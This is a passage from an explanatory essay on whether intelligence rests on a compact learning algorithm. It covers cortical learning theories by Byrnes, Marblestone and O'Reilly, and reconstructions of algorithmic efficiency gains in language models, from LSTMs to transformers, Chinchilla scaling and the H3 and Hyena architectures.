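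The researchers consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate units. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than all at once. The researchers can attribute this to most predictions depending on many units, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related model in which networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify units only after training, that many units don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the theory treats them as independent. The 16-position task illustrates the last problem, since networks could learn it only with help from simpler tasks.

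The theory also usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). In the theory's favor, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that sudden improvements on particular groups of examples can fail to show up in a language model's average loss. Researchers still find the theory useful. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to predict what happens when training text runs short and a model is trained on the same text again, which doesn't supply any new rare skills.

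### How compact a cognitive core would be

A core with a billion weights would be small for a language model but very long for an algorithm. At 2 bits per weight, it would contain 2 billion bits, about 6,000 times as many as a thousand-line program. Some of those bits would store the vocabulary, grammar and common sense it would need to understand a question. So Karpathy could get the core he hopes for without anyone finding the kind of algorithm that the commenter says doesn't exist.

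A core would serve many tasks by design, but it is less clear how much knowledge it could do without. Looking something up works well for a date or the name of a chief executive, because the question shows what is missing. But a doctor has to know that a rare disease exists before she thinks of looking up its symptoms. The experiments on OLMo-2 7B can't settle how much knowledge a core needs, because they supplied the relevant text with the question.

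A billion-weight core would need about 2 billion operations per token, which the commenter puts at a thousandth of what a model that used a trillion weights on every token would need. The difference would be smaller for a mixture-of-experts model. If it used 8.8 per cent of its trillion weights at a time, it would need 88 times as many operations as the core. The core would also need extra operations to process whatever it looked up.

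## Whether the cerebral cortex runs one learning algorithm

A newborn knows hardly any facts but can later learn a language, algebra and how to drive. Much of that learning takes place in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think the whole sheet runs a single learning algorithm. If they are right, engineers might one day copy a learner far more general than DiscoRL that starts with almost no stored knowledge.

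### A uniform sheet

The cortex looks similar almost everywhere. It has about six layers, each with its own types of neuron and pattern of connections, and this arrangement repeats about 100 million times across it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, traces the idea of a single algorithm to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered this uniformity. If the areas for sight and hearing are built alike, perhaps they differ only because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears.

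However, anatomists have known for a century that each function usually occupies nearly the same part of the cortex from one person to the next. This fits Pinker's picture of specialised organs just as well as it fits a single learning algorithm. To tell the two ideas apart, researchers can send an area signals it doesn't normally receive and see what function it develops.

In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex normally do. The area also worked as a visual area, although less well than a normal one. The LessWrong essay suggests that the crude surgery may explain the weaker performance, but an innate difference between the two areas would also explain it.

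Similar evidence comes from people. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes, and brain scans suggest that they process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. Others have learned a primitive kind of sight from a device that passes images to the tongue.

Critics on LessWrong weren't persuaded. One suggested that every area might contain several built-in programs and switch between them according to its input, so the ferrets' auditory cortex might have switched to a visual program instead of learning to see. Another pointed out that the original visual areas were still there and might have contributed to the ferrets' vision. That critic also asked why, if any area can learn anything, the brain doesn't always move a function elsewhere when somebody is born without the usual area. The ferret experiment is good evidence that an area's input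 largely determines what it becomes, but not that all areas start out identical.

Whether the cortex runs one algorithm also depends on what its areas are supposed to share. *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016) discusses three possibilities. The areas might all process their input in the same way, they might all change their connections by the same rule, or they might only exchange signals in a common format while working quite differently inside. Marblestone, a neuroscientist, thought a common format was the most likely and common processing the least.

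Like a language model, the cortex could have a single learning algorithm (a common rule for changing connections) without having a single learned algorithm (common processing across its areas).

### Byrnes's core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex runs a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. He thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. He takes it as proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, and he thinks language models lack that core.

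His main evidence is how versatile people are. Evolution shaped the human brain on the African savannah, yet people with much the same brains invented farming, science and rockets. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better at it within hours, without any change to her brain's basic design.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered despite how much companies have spent on AI. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases and that many short, elegant mathematical proofs were hard to find. He also notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one were correct and complete, he argues, a simulation based on it could do everything the cortex does, but the existing simulations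 have no practical use.

A critic replied that a correct simulation might still be unimpressive, because even the right algorithm would need a good environment and other people to imitate. Byrnes answered that bright, curious children can solve problems without going to school. That is true, but those children still learn language and much else from the people around them.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. These two guesses are consistent with each other. For example, a model with 100 billion weights takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 6 × 10²¹, which a card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about two years. But Byrnes doesn't defend the guesses in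 *Foom & Doom 1*. He bases them on his opinions about what the brain computes, and nobody can check how much computation an unknown algorithm needs.

### What fits in the genome

Byrnes also argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome has roughly 3.1 billion base pairs, which take up just under 0.8 gigabytes at two bits each. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says 3 gigabytes in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, which would be about right if each base pair were stored as a whole byte.

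Nielsen's estimate showed that the genome is too small to list the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, even if the list gave only the neuron each synapse leads to. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome.

But the genome can contain instructions for building a module and repeating it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* suggests that genes can specify every connection in a brain of up to about a thousand neurons, but larger brains need rules for building whole modules. The main visual area of the human cortex has 200 million neurons, yet its instructions may be no longer than those for a much smaller module. Marblestone compares this to a transformer, whose code is hardly longer for eight layers than for three.

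The genome therefore limits the combined length of the learning algorithm, the brain's initial layout and its instincts, but the limit is generous. At 320 bits per line, 6.2 billion bits is equivalent to 19 million lines of code, whereas a programmer can write gradient descent and a transformer in a few pages. Much of the genome deals with keeping cells alive, and we share many genes with yeast, so the part that concerns the cortex must be smaller, though Marblestone couldn't tell Patel by how much. Even one per cent would be equivalent to about 190,000 lines, enough for one short algorithm or hundreds of specialised ones.

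The size of the genome may also understate how much an engineer would have to write. Genes specify proteins, but chemistry determines how those proteins fold and what they do inside a cell. In Kolmogorov complexity terms, the cell is the interpreter that runs the genetic program. An engineer without that interpreter might have to write out some of what the genome leaves to chemistry.

The genome doesn't limit what a person can learn, either. If each synapse stored one bit, an adult's brain would hold 10¹⁴ bits, about 16,000 times as many as the genome.

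### Varied circuits or varied training signals

Gary Marcus, Marblestone and Thomas Dean questioned the uniformity of the cortex in a 2014 essay in *Science*. They thought different areas might perform different computations, and compiled a table of candidates. As Marblestone explained to Karnofsky, evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copy. Hands and feet, for example, come from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. Areas of the cortex might differ like this without anyone noticing, because in 2016 nobody had a detailed wiring map that covered several areas. Even so, Marblestone thought the brain might have only 20 or 30 fundamental processes, few enough for neuroscientists to try to understand them all.

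By then he was already working on the idea that the cortex may have one powerful learning rule, much like the one that trains artificial networks, and that evolution may have put most of its complexity into the training signals. A language model learns mainly from one signal, the error in its prediction of the next token. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone argues that the brain has many such signals and that AI researchers have neglected them.

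The essay draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly innate. The steering subsystem produces rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Squirrels and people have cortexes with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their innate signals differ.

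Learning can extend a simple innate response to new triggers. Suppose a child flinches by instinct when something small and dark moves quickly towards her. Part of her brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever is active in her cortex at the time. Once this predictor has connected spiders with flinching, the word "spider" may be enough to alarm her, although her genome could not have specified a response to an English word. Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors and suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. Patel imagined each innate signal as a line of Python. A thousand lines would take 320,000 bits, or about 0.005 per cent of the genome.

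The main evidence for this view comes from counting cell types. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution wired those regions in detail and left the cortex to learn. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and reflexes, so the variety may have little to do with training signals. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence, because they have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these neurons send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations.

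Marblestone and Byrnes largely agree about how the brain is organised but disagree about what AI is missing. Byrnes thinks the cortex has a much better learning algorithm than language models do. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered learning rules and should pay more attention to training signals. If Marblestone is right, an engineer who copied only the cortex's algorithm might gain very little.

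### Whether the core is already known

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that researchers have already found the simple core: attention, layers of simple units and gradient descent, together with a lot of data and computing power. The reader suspected that people reject this answer because they don't know how the brain works and so imagine its algorithm must be simpler. As evidence, the reader noted that several other architectures perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that the choice of architecture matters little. Another participant answered that all these architectures might share the same limitation.

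The participant also warned against relying on broad similarities between brains and artificial networks. Many relationships in the world are roughly linear, so any good learner would end up doing something like linear regression, whatever its learning algorithm.

The commenter who rejects a master algorithm describes the brain as a set of fairly general-purpose networks that learn from one another's outputs. One network might turn sounds into a compact code, another might do the same for images, and a third might learn how the two codes relate. Some image generators already use this approach. One network compresses pictures, and a second learns to produce the compressed versions, which takes less computation than producing every pixel directly.

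A neuroscientist would understand a region of such a brain by finding out what it learns to predict and which other regions it is connected to. The region's contents would be as hard to describe as a language model's. The commenter also doubts that the cortex has any special method for learning quickly. In the commenter's account, the hippocampus, which holds recent memories, replays each one many times during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns from the repetition. Parts of this account are guesswork.

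### O'Reilly's theory

If gradient descent is the simple core, the brain must have a way to carry it out. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which starts with the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Many scientists have thought the brain couldn't do this.

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) presents a theory of learning in the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex that makes up nearly all of it in humans. Randall O'Reilly is a neuroscientist at the Astera Institute, which also employs Byrnes. He argues that a theory of cortical learning has to show that the algorithm is powerful enough to produce human-level intelligence, that known brain circuits can run it, and that known chemistry can change the synapses in the way it requires. He concludes that only his own theory does all of this, and calls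 that conclusion "deliberately provocative".

In this theory, no neuron has the job of signalling an error. The cortex first predicts what is about to happen and then registers what does happen. Each synapse changes according to the difference in activity between the two moments:

ΔW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x is the activity of the neuron sending signals across the synapse, and y is the activity of the neuron receiving them. A minus sign marks activity during the prediction, and a plus sign marks it during the outcome.

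Suppose an input neuron excites a middle neuron, which excites a prediction neuron. The input neuron's activity stays at 1. During the prediction, the middle neuron's activity is 0.5 and the prediction neuron's is 0.4. The outcome then raises the prediction neuron's activity to 0.9. The prediction neuron also sends signals back to the middle neuron. If that connection has a strength of 0.2, the increase of 0.5 raises the middle neuron's activity by about 0.1, to 0.6.

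The synapse from the input neuron to the middle neuron therefore changes by 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. The synapse from the middle neuron to the prediction neuron changes by 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.34. In practice, a small step size would reduce both changes. Both synapses still get stronger, so the next prediction will be closer to 0.9. Backpropagation would calculate the middle neuron's share of the error by multiplying the prediction error, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, by the strength of the forward connection. The two methods therefore give similar results if the connections in both directions are about equally strong.

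According to O'Reilly, the timing comes from the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex. Some cells in the thalamus receive many ordinary inputs from higher areas of the cortex, which carry the prediction, and a few very strong inputs from lower areas, which carry the outcome. The strong inputs fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. The thalamus sends its activity back to the cortex, so the cortex receives predictions and outcomes in turn. O'Reilly now puts the full cycle at about 200 milliseconds. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), an earlier version of the theory, had outcomes arriving about every 100 milliseconds, so the theory doesn't depend on a precise duration.

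### A test on mouse synapses

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the learning rule in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron while injecting current into the neuron itself. They set both to a low or high level for 100 milliseconds, then to a low or high level for another 100. After ten repetitions, they measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test signal.

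The rival idea, called Hebbian learning, is that a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its simplest form, the change depends on the average of x times y, whatever the order. The table compares the two rules, using the intended firing rates of 25 and 50 times a second:

| Firing rate | x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻ | Average of xy | Response compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
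| 25, then 50 | 1,875 | 1,563 | 142% |
| 50, then 25 | −1,875 | 1,563 | 73% |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 625 | 112% |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 2,500 | 109% |

The large effect of order is strong evidence against the simple Hebbian rule at these synapses. The comparison between rising and constant activity is less certain. The response was 33 percentage points higher after rising activity than after constant high activity, but the reported standard errors of 15 and 8 points give the difference a standard error of about 17. Each condition involved only 11 to 18 neurons, and the receiving neurons often fired less than the researchers intended.

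The neurons also came from the hippocampus rather than the neocortex, and the researchers imposed the two phases themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence that some synapses respond to changes in activity over 200 milliseconds. It doesn't test whether the thalamus alternately supplies predictions and outcomes, or whether a living cortex learns whole tasks this way.

The proposed chemistry is also uncertain. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compete at each synapse, a fast one that strengthens it and a slow one that weakens it. When the firing rate rises from 25 to 50, the fast enzyme soon reflects a rate close to 50, while the slow one still reflects a rate nearer the average of 37.5, so the synapse strengthens. When the rate falls, the synapse weakens, and when the rate stays constant, the two enzymes cancel out. There is evidence that the two enzymes compete, but the difference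 in speed is still a prediction.

In some rival theories, the brain signals errors explicitly. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, cites some evidence for this. Neurons in the visual cortex became more active when what an animal saw briefly didn't match its own movements. O'Reilly sees no significant evidence that the cortex keeps error signals separate as these theories require. The review also cites a conclusion that there is no direct, unequivocal evidence for separate populations of error neurons, though it mentions studies suggesting that some neurons respond preferentially to errors.

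O'Reilly's case depends most on his claim that backpropagation is the only viable candidate, because researchers have explored many alternatives and none has matched its power. He still calls for more experiments on how the brain might carry it out. Byrnes would not accept the argument from failed alternatives, because he thinks the cortex runs an algorithm nobody has found yet. O'Reilly also accepts that the cortex's output neurons have a second, faster way of learning, so even his theory doesn't give the cortex a single learning rule. His preprint and the one by Jang and colleagues came out on the same day in June 2026, so other laboratories have had little time to test the claims.

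### Finding a rule by watching it work

Jang and colleagues learned something about how synapses change by making them change. They couldn't have learned it from a map of the finished connections, because different learning rules can produce similar results. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* notes that many different learning algorithms reproduce features and connections found in the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. Similarly, an engineer would have trouble telling from a language model's weights alone which optimiser had trained it. If neuroscientists discover the cortex's learning algorithm, they will probably do so by studying how brains change.

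Of the four questions, the answer is most clearly yes for the one about range, since people learn an enormous variety of skills with the same basic brain. Nobody knows whether the algorithm is short. O'Reilly's equation fits on one line, but it works only in a brain with a suitable layout and a source of predictions and outcomes. A cortical learning rule would also be separate from most facts, because a newborn has the rule before she learns them. But if Marblestone is right, the rule needs innate signals to direct it, and those signals contain evolved knowledge about what matters to a particular species. An engineer who left them out would have to replace them with something else.

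Any saving would be in training or data, and engineers would have to train an artificial cortex only once, because they could copy the result. If O'Reilly is right, copying the cortex's basic learning rule might save little, because AI companies already use backpropagation. If Byrnes is right, the saving in training would be about a thousandfold. The commenter mentioned the same factor, but to deny that anyone could get such a saving by extracting a trick from a trained network. Discovering a better learning rule in the cortex would not refute that.

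## Where the efficiency gains in training language models came from

Byrnes expects a new learning algorithm to cut the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about a thousand. That compute has already fallen a lot since 2012, so we can check whether a single discovery has ever produced a reduction that large, and whether anyone made such a discovery by reading a trained network's weights.

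### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure these savings with *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. If a second improvement then halves the computation, the combined gain is 6.

Because gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the credit. If a threefold improvement and a twofold improvement combine into a sixfold gain, the first gets log 3 / log 6, or 61 per cent, of the credit and the second gets 39 per cent.

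In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries produced this gain.

They started with a transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. The modern method of encoding each token's position in the text improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.44. A newer formula for the units' output improved it by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of rescaling the activity between layers by a factor of 1.87. Changing how the step size varies during training changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

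The separately measured gains from four of these changes multiply to about 3.5, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they measured only 1.33. They suspect that an old part works worse in a modern network than in the network it was designed for. Studies that test improvements one at a time may therefore overstate their combined effect.

At this small scale, everything the researchers tested, including the move from the older LSTM networks to transformers, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain in efficiency. They multiplied this by estimates from other studies of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, but the total gain was still only 76-fold.

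### Two changes that matter more at scale

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and measured how the loss fell as they used more computation. They assumed that no model can get the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. For a training run of C operations, the loss above that floor was roughly

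LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To halve its excess loss, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much computation. A transformer needs about 1,700 times as much. Each halving therefore makes the transformer's gain 18 times larger. These are the gains that the two formulas imply:

| Operations to train the transformer | Operations for an equally good LSTM | Gain |
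|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

The last row uses the researchers' figure for a large training run in 2023. Their own total is 3,360, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the exponents. They split this total into factors of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 for all the smaller improvements.

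The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, which is 39 per cent of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues report their share as 88 per cent, which is the ratio of log 1,300 to log 3,360. The move to transformers accounts for 72 per cent by itself. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930, roughly what we would get by including the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models.

The better balance between model size and training data is known as the Chinchilla rebalancing, after a DeepMind language model. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in computation on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the data about as fast as the number of weights. For 1.3 × 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion training tokens, while the later formula gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion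 tokens. Kaplan's rule gets worse as computation increases, so the gain from correcting it also increases.

Mixture-of-experts models may be a third case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of their efficiency gain. One estimates it at 7× for 10²² operations, and the other at 20× for 10²⁰. The studies disagree about its size, but both found that it increases with scale.

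Neither of the two large discoveries came from reading trained weights. The inventors of the transformer built it around attention, which engineers had already added to translation networks. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes and compared their losses.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million weights and took about 10¹⁷ operations to train. The LSTM in the last row of the table would take almost 500 million times as many, and nobody has trained one at that scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

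The claim that a few discoveries account for most of the gain is more secure, because it held in every version of the calculation the researchers tried. But it covers only training up to 2023 and the computation needed to reach a given loss. It leaves out techniques that make training faster or more stable without reducing the number of operations.

Yearly rates are also misleading when gains grow with scale, because the gains can increase without any new discovery. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year using the same method. The researchers estimate that its gain over LSTMs would grow by 63 per cent a year. Its gain over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of 2.

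### Rival estimates of yearly progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares four estimates based on records of existing models: two by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The post also gives its author's guess, which includes the further training that developers do after a model has learned from ordinary text.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

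| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from spreading 485 and 35,860 over 11 years, while others are statistical intervals or personal judgements.

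The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The two lowest come from small experiments, which miss any gain that appears only at scale. The higher ones use records of finished models, so they include gains from better data. Most of them also include some of the later training, but the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves it out. Some rest on only a few models, because companies often keep their training computation secret. Others depend on doubtful statistical assumptions. Whitfill argued that the growth rate from one statistical model could be up to nine times too high, because that model assumes every company has equally good methods at any given time.

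Distillation can inflate the estimates too. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. This is a thirtyfold gain only if we leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

Epoch AI also questions whether new algorithms could explain efficiency gains as high as tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out nearly six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

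Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement came from better data. Patel and Han's experiments support him at small scale. Over six years, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than 12 × 3.7 = 44, so the two gains overlapped.

Patel and Han caution that carefully selected text may help large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also think better recipes helped mainly by letting developers train much larger models without the training breaking down. Even so, a large part of the measured progress seems to have come from changing the training text.

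### Architectures that match the transformer

Since 2023, engineers have proposed several replacements for the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and RetNet. These designs need less computation for long texts. Doubling the length of a text doubles their work, whereas with ordinary attention it quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure*, a 2026 blog post, observes that none of these designs has displaced the transformer, and that the decisive gains increasingly come from how developers train their models.

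Some developers combine transformer and Mamba layers in one model. According to *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is*, AI21's Jamba 1.5 has one transformer layer for every seven Mamba layers, and IBM's Bamba-9B performs about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. But comparisons of finished models are weak evidence about architecture, because the developers also used different data and training methods.

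If these designs really are about equally good, that fits the commenter's view. A model that mostly has to absorb a huge library of behaviours from text might learn much the same library with any sufficiently flexible architecture. But engineers tend to abandon designs that fall short of the transformer, so the ones we hear about will usually match it. The combined designs also still use some attention.

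The LSTM is evidence that architecture can matter. At 10¹⁵ operations, it was only about six times less efficient than a transformer, and an engineer might have hoped to close that gap with better settings. Two designs that perform equally well in small experiments could also perform very differently at a larger scale.

### What interpretability has contributed

Interpretability has influenced the design of some of these architectures. The best example is *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), which used the discovery of induction heads to work out why state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, were worse than transformers at language. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

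A state-space model keeps a fixed set of numbers, called its state, and updates it at every token:

new state = A × old state + B × input

In early versions, A and B stayed the same whatever the token was, so the model couldn't choose what to remember. The researchers tested two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the second, associative recall, it saw a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". These are the percentages of correct answers:

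| Model | Marker task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5 | 25 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 |

The two older state-space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens with one another. The researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It can solve the example above in four steps:

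1. One state-space model keeps a record of the previous token.
2. A multiplication lets "2" through only because the token before it was "a".
3. A second state-space model stores the "2".
4. When "a" appears again, another multiplication lets the stored "2" out.

H3 also did better than older state-space models on ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer. A version of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, scoring 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of that last improvement seems to come from mixing the two kinds of layer rather than from H3's design.

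*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first state-space model to close most of the gap with attention in language modeling. It describes H3's main remaining weakness as an update rule that didn't depend on the token. Mamba later removed that restriction.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) used harder versions of the recall tasks to compare designs, then introduced Hyena, a layer without attention that alternates between two operations. The first takes a weighted sum of the earlier inputs, with each weight depending on how far back the input is. The second multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current input, so the text controls what passes through.

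With 335 million weights, Hyena needed 20 per cent fewer operations to match a transformer, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. The Hyena layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of about 64,000. The whole model speeds up by less, because its other layers still have to run.

*LOLAMEME* (2024) argues that the artificial tasks used to evaluate Hyena are few and simple, whereas real language also requires a model to memorise many facts and reason about them. The tasks were still useful because designs that did better on them also did better on ordinary text, but they can't show whether a new architecture will learn everything a transformer does.

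In both cases, engineers learned from interpretability research what a good layer should be able to do. They didn't copy a program out of a transformer, and they still had to train their own models from random weights. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues similarly used induction heads and function-vector heads to study networks that repeat their layers. DiscoRL, the reinforcement-learning rule published in 2025, did come from a trained network, but engineers use it without having extracted it from that network.

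None of the large gains in the estimates above came from an algorithm extracted from trained weights. AI companies may have extracted such algorithms and kept them secret, but there is no public evidence of it.

### Bets on a new learning method

Some well-known researchers think that larger language models won't be enough, and investors have given them a lot of money to look for alternatives. An article in the online AI magazine Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes several of their companies.

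Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion. He wants a system that learns how the world works by predicting a compressed description of what will happen, instead of every word or pixel. It could then try out possible actions in its own model of the world before choosing one. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early system of this kind, followed commands to move objects it had never seen.

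David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. He hopes to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, as AlphaZero did, without imitating people. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs, with $13.5 million, is trying to combine language models with explicit symbols and rules.

These researchers can take some encouragement from the history of the transformer. Switching to it may have made training several hundred times more efficient at the scale of 2023, but a small experiment would have shown little of that gain. A better learning method could look equally unimpressive today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that somebody will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind,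 thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI still needs one or two big ideas.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's language models, including the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. The later discoveries built on the earlier ones, and the next big idea might build on language models in the same way.

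One candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as people use it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader cited Byrnes's argument that a system trained by imitation can't become a true continual learner. Another reader thought the obstacles were mainly practical and economic, and expected companies to work harder on them if scaling stopped producing gains.

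So far, the new companies have shown much less than language models have. The head of Odyssey, which builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly as advanced as language models were at the time of GPT-2. They will need far more data, and video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text. Unreasonable Labs presented a butterfly-inspired design for a strong, light sheet as an early success, but Transformer's journalists got a similar design from Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model.

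AlphaZero is also a less general precedent than it seems, because it relied on the exact rules of its games. Marblestone doubts that people are better learners in general. He thinks we may only be better at learning what matters in the human world. If he is right, a method copied from people might not make learning much more efficient on other tasks.

### The four questions

The transformer and gradient descent, judged together as a learning algorithm, do well on all four questions. The code is short, works on many kinds of data, and contains no knowledge before training. The transformer also appears to train several hundred times more efficiently than an LSTM, although only at large scale. This gain is close to the commenter's factor of a thousand, but it doesn't refute the commenter, because nobody extracted the algorithm from a trained network.

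The rule behind induction heads does come from trained networks, but it has saved much less training computation. Hyena, whose design was based partly on that rule, reduced it by a fifth.

Better data improved training efficiency more than better training recipes did in Patel and Han's experiments, but data doesn't meet two of the criteria for a master algorithm. A collection of text is far too long to count as a compact algorithm, and nobody could separate it from the knowledge it contains.

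## What taking a system apart can and cannot explain

Nobody has fulfilled Davis's hope of rewriting a mind as code, perhaps because researchers haven't yet learned how to take such systems apart. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand completely.

### A computer chip as a test animal

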